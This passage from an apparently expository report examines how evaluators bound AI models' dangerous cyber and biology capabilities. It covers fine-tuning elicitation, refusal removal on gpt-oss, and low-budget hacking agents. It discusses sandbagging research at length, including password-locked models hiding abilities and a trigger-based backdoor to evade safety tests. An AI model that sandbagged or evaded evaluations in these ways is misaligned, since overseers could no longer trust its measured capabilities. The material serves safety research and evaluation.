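An evaluator who had multiplied component scores to get an upper bound on these tasks would have set it far too low. The tasks were harmless office work, but underestimates matter when the capability is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart add that a bound could also be too low because a model that narrowly fails every component task might pick up the missing skill during a long run, from what it reads and tries.

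Multiplying success rates on component tasks can also overstate the chance of finishing the whole task. Each component task starts from a clean state, whereas late steps in a real run may be harder because of the agent's earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that earlier errors led to later ones in roughly 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33 percent on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48 percent on ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. These estimates rest on people's judgements about which steps were correct, and the paper calls those judgements subjective.

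We can't know in advance whether component scores will overestimate or underestimate the full-task score, so they can't replace the full run. They are useful for finding the hard step and deciding what to train on. A score that might serve as a bound has to come from running the fine-tuned model on the entire task.

### Whether the result will last

Barnett and Thiergart illustrate the danger of later techniques with a case from 2024. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of security weaknesses, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one common type of memory error. Project Naptime, from Google's security researchers, then gave the same model a better scaffold without retraining it. The model exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The first test was evidently a light one, so part of the jump reflects poor elicitation rather than later progress,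 but anyone who relied on the 5 percent would have underestimated the model either way.

Barnett and Thiergart also think that models with more training as agents may depend less on scaffolds, which would shrink such jumps, but they call this very uncertain. One reason for doubt is that hacking scores were still rising when McFadyen and colleagues' models ran out of tokens, so cheaper computation alone would let an attacker go further than the evaluators did.

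A commenter on *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* objects that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet on the day of release, because others later fine-tune it and build scaffolds for it. Someone agrees in reply, but adds that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

Developers can either forecast how much a model will gain from later techniques or watch for new ones and repeat the test as methods improve, according to both Clymer and colleagues and Redwood Research. The red team reads the same published research as the lone attacker, so a repeated test can keep pace with that attacker. But repeating the test protects people only if the developer can respond to a bad result by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, which requires that the weights stay secure. Once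 other people have the weights, the developer can rely only on a forecast, which must hold indefinitely. A developer who keeps control of the weights can make the much weaker claim that the bound will hold until the next test.

### Deciding with a conditional bound

The objections show that no evaluator can prove a ceiling on what a model could ever do. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs something weaker, namely enough confidence that a given actor won't cross a given threshold within a given time. If $S$ is the highest score that any version of the model achieved after fine-tuning, $T$ is the threshold of concern, and $m$ is the safety margin, the rule is

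$$S + m < T$$

Part of the margin is needed to cover sampling error. If a model fails all of 10 runs, its true chance of finishing could still be as high as 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To get that figure below 1 percent, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row. On long ranges, this alone makes a score of zero less reassuring.

There is no formula for the rest of the margin, which covers better elicitation by the attacker and techniques developed later. Balesni and colleagues suggest extrapolating from how much elicitation has improved results in the past. This would be a rough guide, since a margin wide enough to cover GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5 to 71 percent would rule out almost any model.

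Adding percentage points to the final score is also a poor way to express a margin on a long task. With a ten-point margin, the model that finishes only 2.8 percent of its runs because of one hard step would be put at about 13 percent. But if an attacker brought that step up to the level of the others, the model would finish 54 percent.

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the margin in difficulty, which is the gap between the full harmful task and the hardest version the model can do. To find it, evaluators test the model on component tasks and easier versions of the harmful task. In the 20-step example, they could do the hard step for the model and let it attempt the rest. It would then finish 56 percent of the time, which would show that the bound depended entirely on one step. A model that still failed with half of the attack done for it would have a much larger margin, even if both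 models had scored close to zero on the full task.

Clymer and colleagues think such evaluations can be strong evidence when the margin is large, and they give GPT-2, a model from 2019, as an example of a safe case. Barnett and Thiergart would not make evaluations the main basis for any such decision. They recommend that developers set red lines much more conservatively than reliable tests would call for and commit to halting development when a model crosses one, at least until they have a more principled argument that continuing is safe. They also warn that commercial pressure will encourage people to explain away a bad result by saying the tests are immature.

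Both positions accept that evaluators can outdo a weak attacker, and both want a margin between the measured score and the dangerous level. They differ on how much a low score can justify. The four premises are plausible enough to support a release when the attacker is a lone amateur, the weights are secure, the bound expires at the next test, and the model fails even the easier versions of the tasks. When the attacker is a well-funded state, or anyone can retrain the weights for years, evaluators can't show that they match the attacker or that their result will last, so they can't know how large the margin must be.

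The method also becomes less useful as models improve. Clymer and colleagues rate inability arguments as weak for highly capable systems, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. Claude Mythos Preview finished some runs of AISI's range without being fine-tuned for the task. For small, undefended networks of that kind, this lower bound was enough to show that safeguards were needed, and an upper bound would matter only for harder targets.

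## Revealing a capability and teaching a new one

Even if all four premises of the upper-bound argument hold, a developer can object that the evaluators tested a different model from the one the public will get. Suppose the released model finishes AISI's 32-step range in 2 percent of its runs, and a copy trained on 2,000 related tasks finishes it in 40 percent. The developer could reply that the evaluators trained the copy to hack, so its 40 percent success rate shows what the training data can teach and is no evidence of what the released model could already do.

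The objection is clearly right for some small skills. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to evade a safety test by responding to a trigger, such as the date 2024 in its prompt. Even GPT-2 could probably learn to do this, so a test after such training would show only that the training had worked. Carrying out a network attack takes much more skill, and it is less obvious how much of that skill a few weeks of training could teach.

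### What it means to have a capability

Training reveals a capability if it gets the model to use one it already had, and teaches a capability if the model did not have it before. It is hard to define what it means for a model to have a capability it doesn't show. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For example, a prompt for translating French words may ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French dictionary.

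It is hard to show that a model lacks an ability in this sense, because a prompt that nobody has found might elicit it. The model's score before fine-tuning doesn't show this either. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model with a latent ability and a model with none can start from the same score, and both can improve with more data.

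The training method alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that demonstrations and rewards can each do either, even though a reward contains no worked answer. Very good demonstrations can teach behaviour the model would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only make existing behaviour more frequent.

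### Telling the two apart

If a model improves after fine-tuning on only a few examples, that suggests it already had the capability. Such a model only has to learn to use the ability on this task, and one example may be enough for that, whereas a model without the ability has to learn all of it from the data. Donoway and colleagues compare learning a skill from scratch to collecting coupons. If a skill has $n$ separate parts and each example shows one of them at random, the model needs on average $n(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n})$ examples to see every part at least once. For 50 parts, that is about 225 examples.

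They also propose a measure of how much a model has absorbed from its training data, called excess description length:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\right]$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's loss on example $i$ just before it trains on that example. The loss is low when the model gives the right answer a high probability. $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Two models might both start at a loss of 2 bits and end at 0.5 after 1,000 examples. If one drops to 0.5 after a single example, its EDL is 1.5 bits. If the other improves steadily over all 1,000, its EDL is about 750 bits. Only the second model had much to learn, even though both started and ended at the same loss.

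*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to real models, reports that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance. When Donoway and colleagues taught models a skill such as multiplication in advance, a later task that would have required teaching a new ability only required revealing an existing one, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. So far the measure covers only supervised fine-tuning, and its value depends on the training algorithm. Evaluators who use it should score only the answers, because a model that is only learning the answer format also improves quickly at first.

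Counting trained parameters gives a similar check. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95 percent of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Models have billions of parameters, and a hundred seems too few to hold a complex new skill.

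Even when a model succeeds after training on only a few examples, it may have learned something new. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), most models came close to perfect play at tic-tac-toe after training on one record of a successful game, but they only had to repeat the recorded moves because the computer opponent always replied in the same way. An existing capability can also take many examples to reveal. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds to recover the multiple-choice ability they had hidden, probably because a single-letter answer conveys so little information.

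Evaluators can also check whether the gain extends to held-out tasks unlike the training tasks. If training on a narrow set of tasks improves performance broadly, this suggests that the model already had a general ability and has started to use it. Improvement only on tasks similar to the training tasks suggests that the model learned those tasks during training. This comparison can fail as well, because a model can learn a general habit, such as rechecking its work, from a narrow set of tasks. And if an ability is suppressed on only one kind of task, training on other kinds may not restore it.

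The third comparison is to give a weaker model the same training. If it gains as much, the data probably supplied the skill, as the tic-tac-toe record did. If only the stronger model gains, it may have drawn on a capability it already had. This second result is weaker evidence, since a stronger model may also learn faster from the same data.

A stricter check is to train on material that does not contain the skill. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning that gives out rewards at random, so the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct. If the model's score still goes up, it can't have learned the answers from the reward. Greenblatt and colleagues got a similar result by accident. As a sanity check, they took models that had a hidden ability and had been imitating a weak model, and trained them on that weak model's answers. Scores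 rose slightly on two of four tasks.

### One agent, three comparisons

The evaluators could apply the three comparisons to the developer's agent. They would score it before training, after 10 examples and after all 2,000. They would repeat this on networks of a different design, and then with a weaker model. The figures below are hypothetical, and each assumes 50 runs.

| | Before training | After 10 examples | After 2,000 examples |
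|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 32-step range | 2% | 22% | 40% |
| Agent, unlike networks | 4% | 22% | 24% |
| Weaker model, 32-step range | 0% | 2% | 18% |

The first 10 examples added 20 points on the range and 18 on the unlike networks, but only 2 for the weaker model. One would expect this if the agent could already attack networks and the examples mostly corrected a bad habit, such as stopping to ask for approval. The other 1,990 examples added 18 points on the range, 2 on the unlike networks and 16 for the weaker model, so they probably taught something specific to networks of this type. If both explanations are correct, the developer's objection is about half right.

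These figures are imprecise. An agent that finishes 11 of 50 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from 13 to 35 percent, and narrowing that range would take more runs than the 450 the table already requires. End-to-end scores also distort the comparison between models. Under the earlier formula for independent steps, the weaker model's rise from 2 to 18 percent corresponds to a rise in its pass rate per step from 88 to 95 percent, while the agent's rise from 22 to 40 percent corresponds to a rise from 95 to 97. The later training therefore improved the weaker model's pass rate per step much more than the agent's, even though their end-to-end gains were similar, at 16 and 18 points. Scores on component tasks would make this difference easier to see.

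### Experiments with deliberately hidden abilities

With a natural model, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Researchers have therefore built models with abilities they hid on purpose, to see whether training brings them back. The usual design is the password-locked model, which performs well if the prompt contains a password and poorly otherwise. The password shows how good the model really is, so researchers can calculate what share of the hidden performance the training recovered:

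$$r = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{locked score}}{\text{score with password} - \text{locked score}}$$

Greenblatt and colleagues set the pattern for later work in 2024, using locked models that imitated models as small as 1 billion parameters. Good demonstrations brought $r$ close to 1 in coding, mathematics and multiple choice. But when the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, a large gap remained however many demonstrations they used. Training on 512 demonstrations from one locked domain also usually restored performance in the others as well as training on all of them did, even when each domain had its own password. Training on a domain that wasn't locked was not very effective.

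In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues hid models' abilities more robustly. One model had a password lock, and another had further training that changed its internal representations as well as its answers. According to Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning could still recover the hidden abilities, but steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, failed on the second kind of model.

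Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether investigators could tell which models were hiding capabilities, or "sandbagging". A red team prepared five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters that imitated an 8-billion-parameter model unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. The other three were benign, though the red team gave two of them odd behaviors to arouse suspicion. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training any of them, and classified one of the five correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

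Those totals greatly understate how well the training worked. For each model and task, the blue team took one record of a Claude model solving a problem, fine-tuned the model on it for many passes, and kept the version that scored best. This lifted Cedar above its password score every time. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but the researchers later found that one example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

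But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the recovery rate is about 2.7 and some 22 points of the gain need another explanation. The single example may have taught Oak something about these challenges. It may also have revealed an ability that ordinary Llama 3.3 has but doesn't normally use, and which the password therefore didn't unlock either. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their original models may have been underperforming before anybody locked them. Choosing the best pass by its test score also inflates the result slightly. So even in an experiment built around a known hidden ability, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from revealing an ability and how much from teaching one.

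The benign models also improved. One gained 10 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, which was the minimum gap the rules required of a sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it.

The choice of training task made a large difference. Training Cedar on one science question improved its hacking score by 17 points, but Oak's hacking score did not improve after training on other kinds of task. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of either model's lost performance and lowered most scores, though earlier studies had succeeded with refusal data closer to the tests. This is a problem for evaluators who train on component tasks and hold out the full attack. If they keep the component tasks very different from the attack to avoid teaching it, a model that underperforms only on full attacks might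 not improve.

Work from 2026 includes both higher recovery rates and reasons to distrust them. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovering 94 to 101 percent of the hidden performance in eleven locked models, of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by intervening on their internal activity. As its title indicates, this roughly matched fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that an evaluator can recover part of a hidden ability without training the model, by writing the opening words of its answer. Those words can hardly teach a skill, so the model must already have had the ability.

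*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that when a hidden ability is trivial to recover, success shows that the ability was poorly hidden, not that the method is strong. It describes password-locked models as easy to unlock by prompting and further training, and reports models that resist both better. The recovery rates near 100 percent therefore show that fine-tuning can undo a simple lock, but they are weaker evidence about a model that hides an ability in some other way.

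### How closely this resembles natural failure on long tasks

Password-locked models are trained in both behaviours, and Greenblatt and colleagues suspect that this makes the good behaviour unusually easy to bring out. They tested this on tiny models of 18 million parameters. Models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but all of them eventually unlocked, and none needed many examples.

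None of these experiments covers long agentic tasks. Nearly all the tasks were short and had clear answers, and the closest to an attack were Oak's capture-the-flag challenges. A locked model also has only one fault, whereas an agent that fails a 32-step attack may have several. It may lose track of earlier findings, misread its tools, give up too soon and forget to check its work. If it has ten such faults and each example corrects one of the ten at random, with repeats possible, the coupon calculation gives an average of 29 examples to correct them all. At 20 expert hours per demonstration, that would take nearly 600 hours. Even if the agent already had every skill the attack needs, it would improve so slowly that the training would seem to be teaching it new ones.

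Sandbagging that a model does for its own reasons could be harder to remove than a password lock, or easier to notice. Taylor and colleagues point out that such a model might perform well when it detects that it is in training and still underperform elsewhere. It might also have to reason its way to underperforming, and that reasoning could reveal the sandbagging. Redwood Research is fairly optimistic about removing it, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule that training should convey quickly whatever the cause. It thinks success on a few varied test models would be reasonably strong evidence. But these experiments can confirm recovery only up to a level of performance that someone has already seen, and a model that was never deliberately locked has no password that would show what it could do on the 32-step range.

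### Whether the distinction matters

An attacker has no reason to care where an ability came from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* defines what is reachable from a model as the best expected performance anyone could get from it with a given training budget. In symbols:

$$R_B(\theta_0) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_B} \mathbb{E}\left[J(a(\theta_0))\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the released model, $\mathcal{A}_B$ is the set of training procedures that fit within budget $B$, and $J$ is the score. The formula does not depend on whether the model already had the ability. If an attacker can download the weights and teach the model to break into networks over a weekend, then the model has that ability for the purpose of assessing misuse, and the developer's objection fails.

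The best reply is that the distinction still determines how hard a dangerous ability is to obtain. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability, while an ability that has to be taught presents a higher and more predictable barrier. If a team of specialists took a year to build the 2,000 training tasks, the 40 percent partly reflects what the specialists contributed. If an older model that anyone can already download gains as much from the same tasks, withholding the new model would not prevent much misuse.

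The objection is much stronger when the worry is what the released model might do by itself. That model can use the abilities in its own weights and anything it picks up during a run, but not skills the evaluators trained into a copy. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of having a capability fits this case, because they meant it to cover what a misaligned model could exploit, not what someone with the weights could train into it. A score that includes taught skills overstates the danger, and a developer who relied on it might restrict a model that could not have carried out the attack alone.

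The case for using the higher score anyway is that subtracting the gains that seem taught could remove an ability the model was hiding. The comparisons are least reliable for such models, where a mistake would be worst. Oak had a hidden hacking ability that training on other tasks did not bring out, and training it on hacking did not improve its performance on those tasks. An evaluator looking for broad gains would have wrongly concluded that the training taught Oak to hack. A model that resisted its training and improved slowly would also look as if it were learning.

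It makes sense to report how the score rises with the number of examples and to interpret the results separately for each threat. The hypothetical agent's score is 40 percent for an attacker who could assemble the 2,000 tasks and 22 percent for one with a handful of examples. 22 percent is also a reasonable working estimate for the agent acting alone, but the developer can't treat it as an upper limit without separate evidence that the agent isn't sandbagging and that the later gains didn't come from correcting many small faults.

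## How much fine-tuning has added on agentic tasks

The agent that went from 2 to 40 percent was hypothetical, and there are few real measurements of such gains. The most thorough comes from OpenAI, which fine-tuned its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025 and found clear improvement in biology and almost none in hacking. Cheaper experiments on weaker models found larger gains in hacking, but much of the improvement came from extra attempts and better prompts.

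### Early estimates

The first broad estimates covered all improvements made after a model's initial training. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed five kinds of published methods: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating new training data. They converted each method's benefit into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most methods had gains of more than fivefold, and some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and nobody can convert a compute-equivalent gain into a model's chance of completing a network attack.

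METR's 2024 experiments with GPT-4, described earlier, measured success on agent tasks directly. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's own training.

Both estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because developers make many of these improvements before release. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to browse the web, run code and call other tools. Adding tool use to such a model today will probably help less than the 2023 figures suggest. Tests that compare a finished model's scores on dangerous tasks before and after further training are a better guide.

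### OpenAI's training of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b, a model with about 117 billion parameters, as dangerous as possible before publishing it. OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model to "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. The attacker it imagined has technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, access to relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

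The researchers trained gpt-oss for two domains, biology and cybersecurity. They left out the framework's third category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold there. The model had also already been trained on many software engineering and research problems, so they expected more of that training to add little.

The first step removed refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers to unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. The second step was reinforcement learning in each domain, with the same software that OpenAI uses to train its reasoning models.

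For biology, gpt-oss practised answering questions with a web browser. Its training material included public and internal question sets and browsing tasks from an earlier OpenAI product. In early experiments, it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

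The largest improvement was on long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model passed the expert score of about 20 percent. Much of this rise came from removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to that and to the browser. On protocol debugging, where refusals were not the problem, the model stayed below the experts even after the targeted training.

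The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged below High. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and below it on the other three. On four further tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Nobody had fine-tuned DeepSeek's model or the other two open-weight models in the comparison, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Fine-tuning them all with equal effort would probably have made gpt-oss stand out less.

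**Cybersecurity.** The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which it attempted from a command line with standard security tools. It could also browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The training challenges were at high-school or college level, or had no assigned level. The team used a separate public set, Cybench, to decide when to stop training, and held out the professional-level challenges for the final test.

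On those professional challenges, the score rose by less than the margin of error. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3. Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and a scaffold in which the model proposed several actions at each step and chose the best. Neither method added more than 4 points.

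Removing refusals and training with a browser had helped in biology but helped little here. The released model never refused the hacking tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to use it in 74 percent of cases, and it found something helpful in only 4 percent. Most of the remaining failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, had trouble with its tools, and abandoned promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that training on hacking tasks did not fix these problems, since gpt-oss had already had extensive training as an agent.

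Some of these failures may be harder to fix than they look, because they persisted through a serious attempt at reinforcement learning. They resemble the easily repaired failures that METR calls spurious, which might otherwise suggest that OpenAI stopped too soon.

The way OpenAI scored the challenges could also have hidden an improvement. It reports the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. Suppose a model solves a challenge on 20 percent of its attempts and training raises this to 50 percent. If the attempts are independent, the reported score goes from

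$$1 - 0.8^{12} \approx 0.93 \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.5^{12} \approx 1.00$$

The model has become two and a half times as reliable, but its score has risen by only 7 points. The score is a suitable measure for an attacker who can retry freely, but it understates a gain in reliability that would matter a great deal in a long attack.

Retrying has its own limits. Wallace and colleagues fitted the following curve to the results, where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $k$ is the number of attempts:

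$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent. A smaller $\alpha$ accounts for a model repeating its mistakes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. Based on the fitted curve, reaching 75 percent on the professional challenges would take an estimated 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching open-source code on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

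### The full cyber ranges

OpenAI also ran the models on five cyber ranges, in which an agent has to chain several steps in a simulated network. It rated four as easy and one as medium. Every model scored 0 percent, including o3 and every version of gpt-oss.

OpenAI's two accounts differ on how the models did when given hints in the form of a rough plan of attack. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints". According to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the model card's results are for the released version, which might explain the difference.

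The disagreement matters for the safety margin as Clymer and colleagues measure it, because a range with hints is an easier version of the full task. A model that fails even when given a plan is further from being dangerous than one that succeeds once it has the plan.

A score of zero also says little about how much the training helped. OpenAI ran 30 trials for each evaluation. Suppose that an attack has ten independent steps, and that training raises the model's chance of passing each one from 60 to 70 percent. Its chance of finishing goes from

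$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.006 \quad\text{to}\quad 0.7^{10} \approx 0.028$$

The model has become more than four times as likely to finish, but it still has a 42 percent chance of failing all 30 trials, which would look the same as no improvement. Counting completed steps, as AISI does on its 32-step range, would have shown more of the improvement.

### What the outside reviewers said

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR, and the researcher Daniel Kang to examine the method as outside reviewers. They commented on the methods and results but did not repeat the training, which OpenAI says would have taken too many resources.

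METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it did not assess the decision to release the weights. It made 17 recommendations and counts eight as implemented, including five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six for additional evaluations.

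One of METR's suggestions was to train on biology data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI did this with the protocols that o3 had altered. ProtocolQA mattered most because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology evaluations on which o3 had not already beaten the expert score. The first version overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

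METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published the criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders therefore know roughly what $S$ is in the rule $S + m < T$, but they don't know the threshold $T$, so they can't check whether the model was safely below it.

An attacker could also be stronger than the one in the threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights for others to build on. OpenAI considered this scenario out of scope.

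Wallace and colleagues name further limits. Their scaffolds were basic and their training sets were small. The training sets covered cryptography well but contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also suspect that restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training might add more than reinforcement learning did. Their only evidence on this suggests otherwise, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. They concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

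That conclusion is reasonable for the attacker they described. Few people with a million dollars would train a model better than OpenAI did, so evaluators seldom have stronger grounds for claiming that their training matches an attacker's. There is much weaker support for the premise that training on single challenges helps a model carry out a full attack, since the model scored zero on the ranges both before and after training.

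### What $36 of computing can do

Earlier in 2025, a group led from Princeton had studied the opposite case, an attacker with almost no money. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker 8 hours, costing less than $36 at cloud prices, on an H100, a graphics processor used for AI. The attacker could not consult a stronger model or bring in outside knowledge, so the agent could improve only by learning from its own attempts and whether they succeeded.

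The agent ran on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The main test used 90 challenges from a competition for high-school students, with 54 for development and 36 held out. The agent solved 58 percent of the held-out challenges in a single attempt with up to 20 rounds of interaction.

Wei and colleagues compared five ways to improve it:

- making repeated attempts at the same challenge;
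- allowing more rounds of interaction in each attempt;
- having the model read its last failed attempt and rewrite its own instructions;
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow, meaning how it plans and uses its tools;
- self-training, which fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts.

The best result within the budget was more than 40 percent above the baseline of 58 percent, or above 81 percent. It came from rewriting the instructions after each failure, without any training. The comparison favors the improved agent, because it had several attempts and the baseline agent had one. If every challenge were equally hard and attempts were independent, one retry would raise the baseline agent's success rate from 58 to 82 percent. Real challenges differ in difficulty, so it takes more than one retry, but some of the gain still comes from counting more attempts.

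For self-training, the agent attempted each of the 54 development challenges once and solved 33. Wei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the records of those 33 successes. After five passes through the records, the model did better than the original on the held-out challenges, whether it had one attempt or several. Because the model trained only on its own successes, this is closer to revealing an ability than to teaching one. The experiment is also small, so a single challenge out of 36 changes the score by almost 3 points.

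After ten passes of training, the model was better at solving development challenges on the first attempt, but it produced less varied solutions and did worse when it had many attempts. Suppose, for example, that a model solves each of ten challenges half the time. Its single-attempt score is 50 percent, and with ten attempts at each challenge it will almost certainly solve them all. If more training leaves it solving six challenges every time and the other four never, its single-attempt score rises to 60 percent, but its ten-attempt score falls from nearly 100 percent to 60 percent.

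Which version is more dangerous depends on whether the attacker can retry. On a live network, the first mistake may lock an account, so the attacker needs an agent that works the first time and has to improve it beforehand through self-training or a better workflow. Wei and colleagues found that these methods take more computation, because the attacker must build a practice set and search for good settings. At very small compute budgets, they expect most of the risk to come from retries and rewritten prompts, which work mainly where the attacker can start over.

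The experiments used only simple methods, and a real attacker could add reinforcement learning, a web browser, or advice from a human who reads the failed attempts.

### Open models trained to hack

Other researchers have trained open models specifically as hacking agents. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes fine-tuning Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 486 successful attempts by two other open-weight models, then testing them on three established sets of challenges. Unlike the Princeton agent, these models learned from other models' attempts, so they could acquire skills they did not already have.

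*Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes training models without running any challenges. The researchers converted people's written solutions into simulated records of an agent at work, and report that models trained on these records closed the gap between open and proprietary models. They also found and repaired faults affecting 6 percent of existing capture-the-flag benchmarks, so a difference of a few points between two models can come from broken challenges rather than training.

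The most recent of these studies, *Feyospace-v1* (Li et al., 2026), reports that supervised fine-tuning improved three recent Qwen models by an average of 23.76 percent on CyberGym, a benchmark built on vulnerabilities in real software, and 10.49 percent on capture-the-flag challenges. The paper is a preprint in which the developers report on their own fine-tuned models, and the gain would mean less if the training data overlapped with the benchmark.

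A model's score on CyberGym can also rise substantially without any training. *CyberGym* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 solved 7.7 percent of the tasks with minimal reasoning and 22.0 percent with high reasoning. An evaluator who fine-tuned a model and raised its reasoning setting at the same time could easily mistake the resulting gain for an effect of the training. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by using the highest reasoning setting throughout. *CyberGym* also reports that four scaffolds had similar overall scores but little overlap in the tasks they solved, so an attacker who ran all four would solve more tasks than any one score suggests.

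The table puts the measured changes side by side. Two of the rows involve no training and are there for comparison.

| Study and base model | Method | Cost | Test tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Refusal removal, then reinforcement learning with a browser | Attacker's assumed budget: $1 million or more | Single long-form biology questions | 0% (refused) | Above the expert score of about 20% |
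| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Reinforcement learning on 264 hacking challenges | Same | Single professional challenges, 12 attempts | Within error of the score after training | 3 points below o3 |
| Wallace and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | Same | Same | Multi-step cyber ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Self-training on 33 successes | Small; the study's budget was under $36 | Single high-school challenges, up to 20 rounds | 58% on one attempt | Higher, with one attempt or several |
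| Wei and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Rewritten prompts and retries, no training | Under $36 | Same | 58% on one attempt | Above 81% over several attempts |
| Li and colleagues, three Qwen models | Supervised fine-tuning | Not given | CyberGym tasks | Varies by model | Average gain of 23.76%; one model reached 63.24% |
| *CyberGym*, GPT-5 | More reasoning, no training | Not given | CyberGym tasks | 7.7% | 22.0% |

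### Whether well-trained agents have less to gain

Fine-tuning may add little once a developer has trained a model well as an agent. The gpt-oss result on hacking supports this. OpenAI assumed an attacker with almost 28,000 times the Princeton budget and found no clear improvement. The remaining failures were general weaknesses of agents, which hacking practice didn't fix. METR had tentatively expected something similar in 2024.

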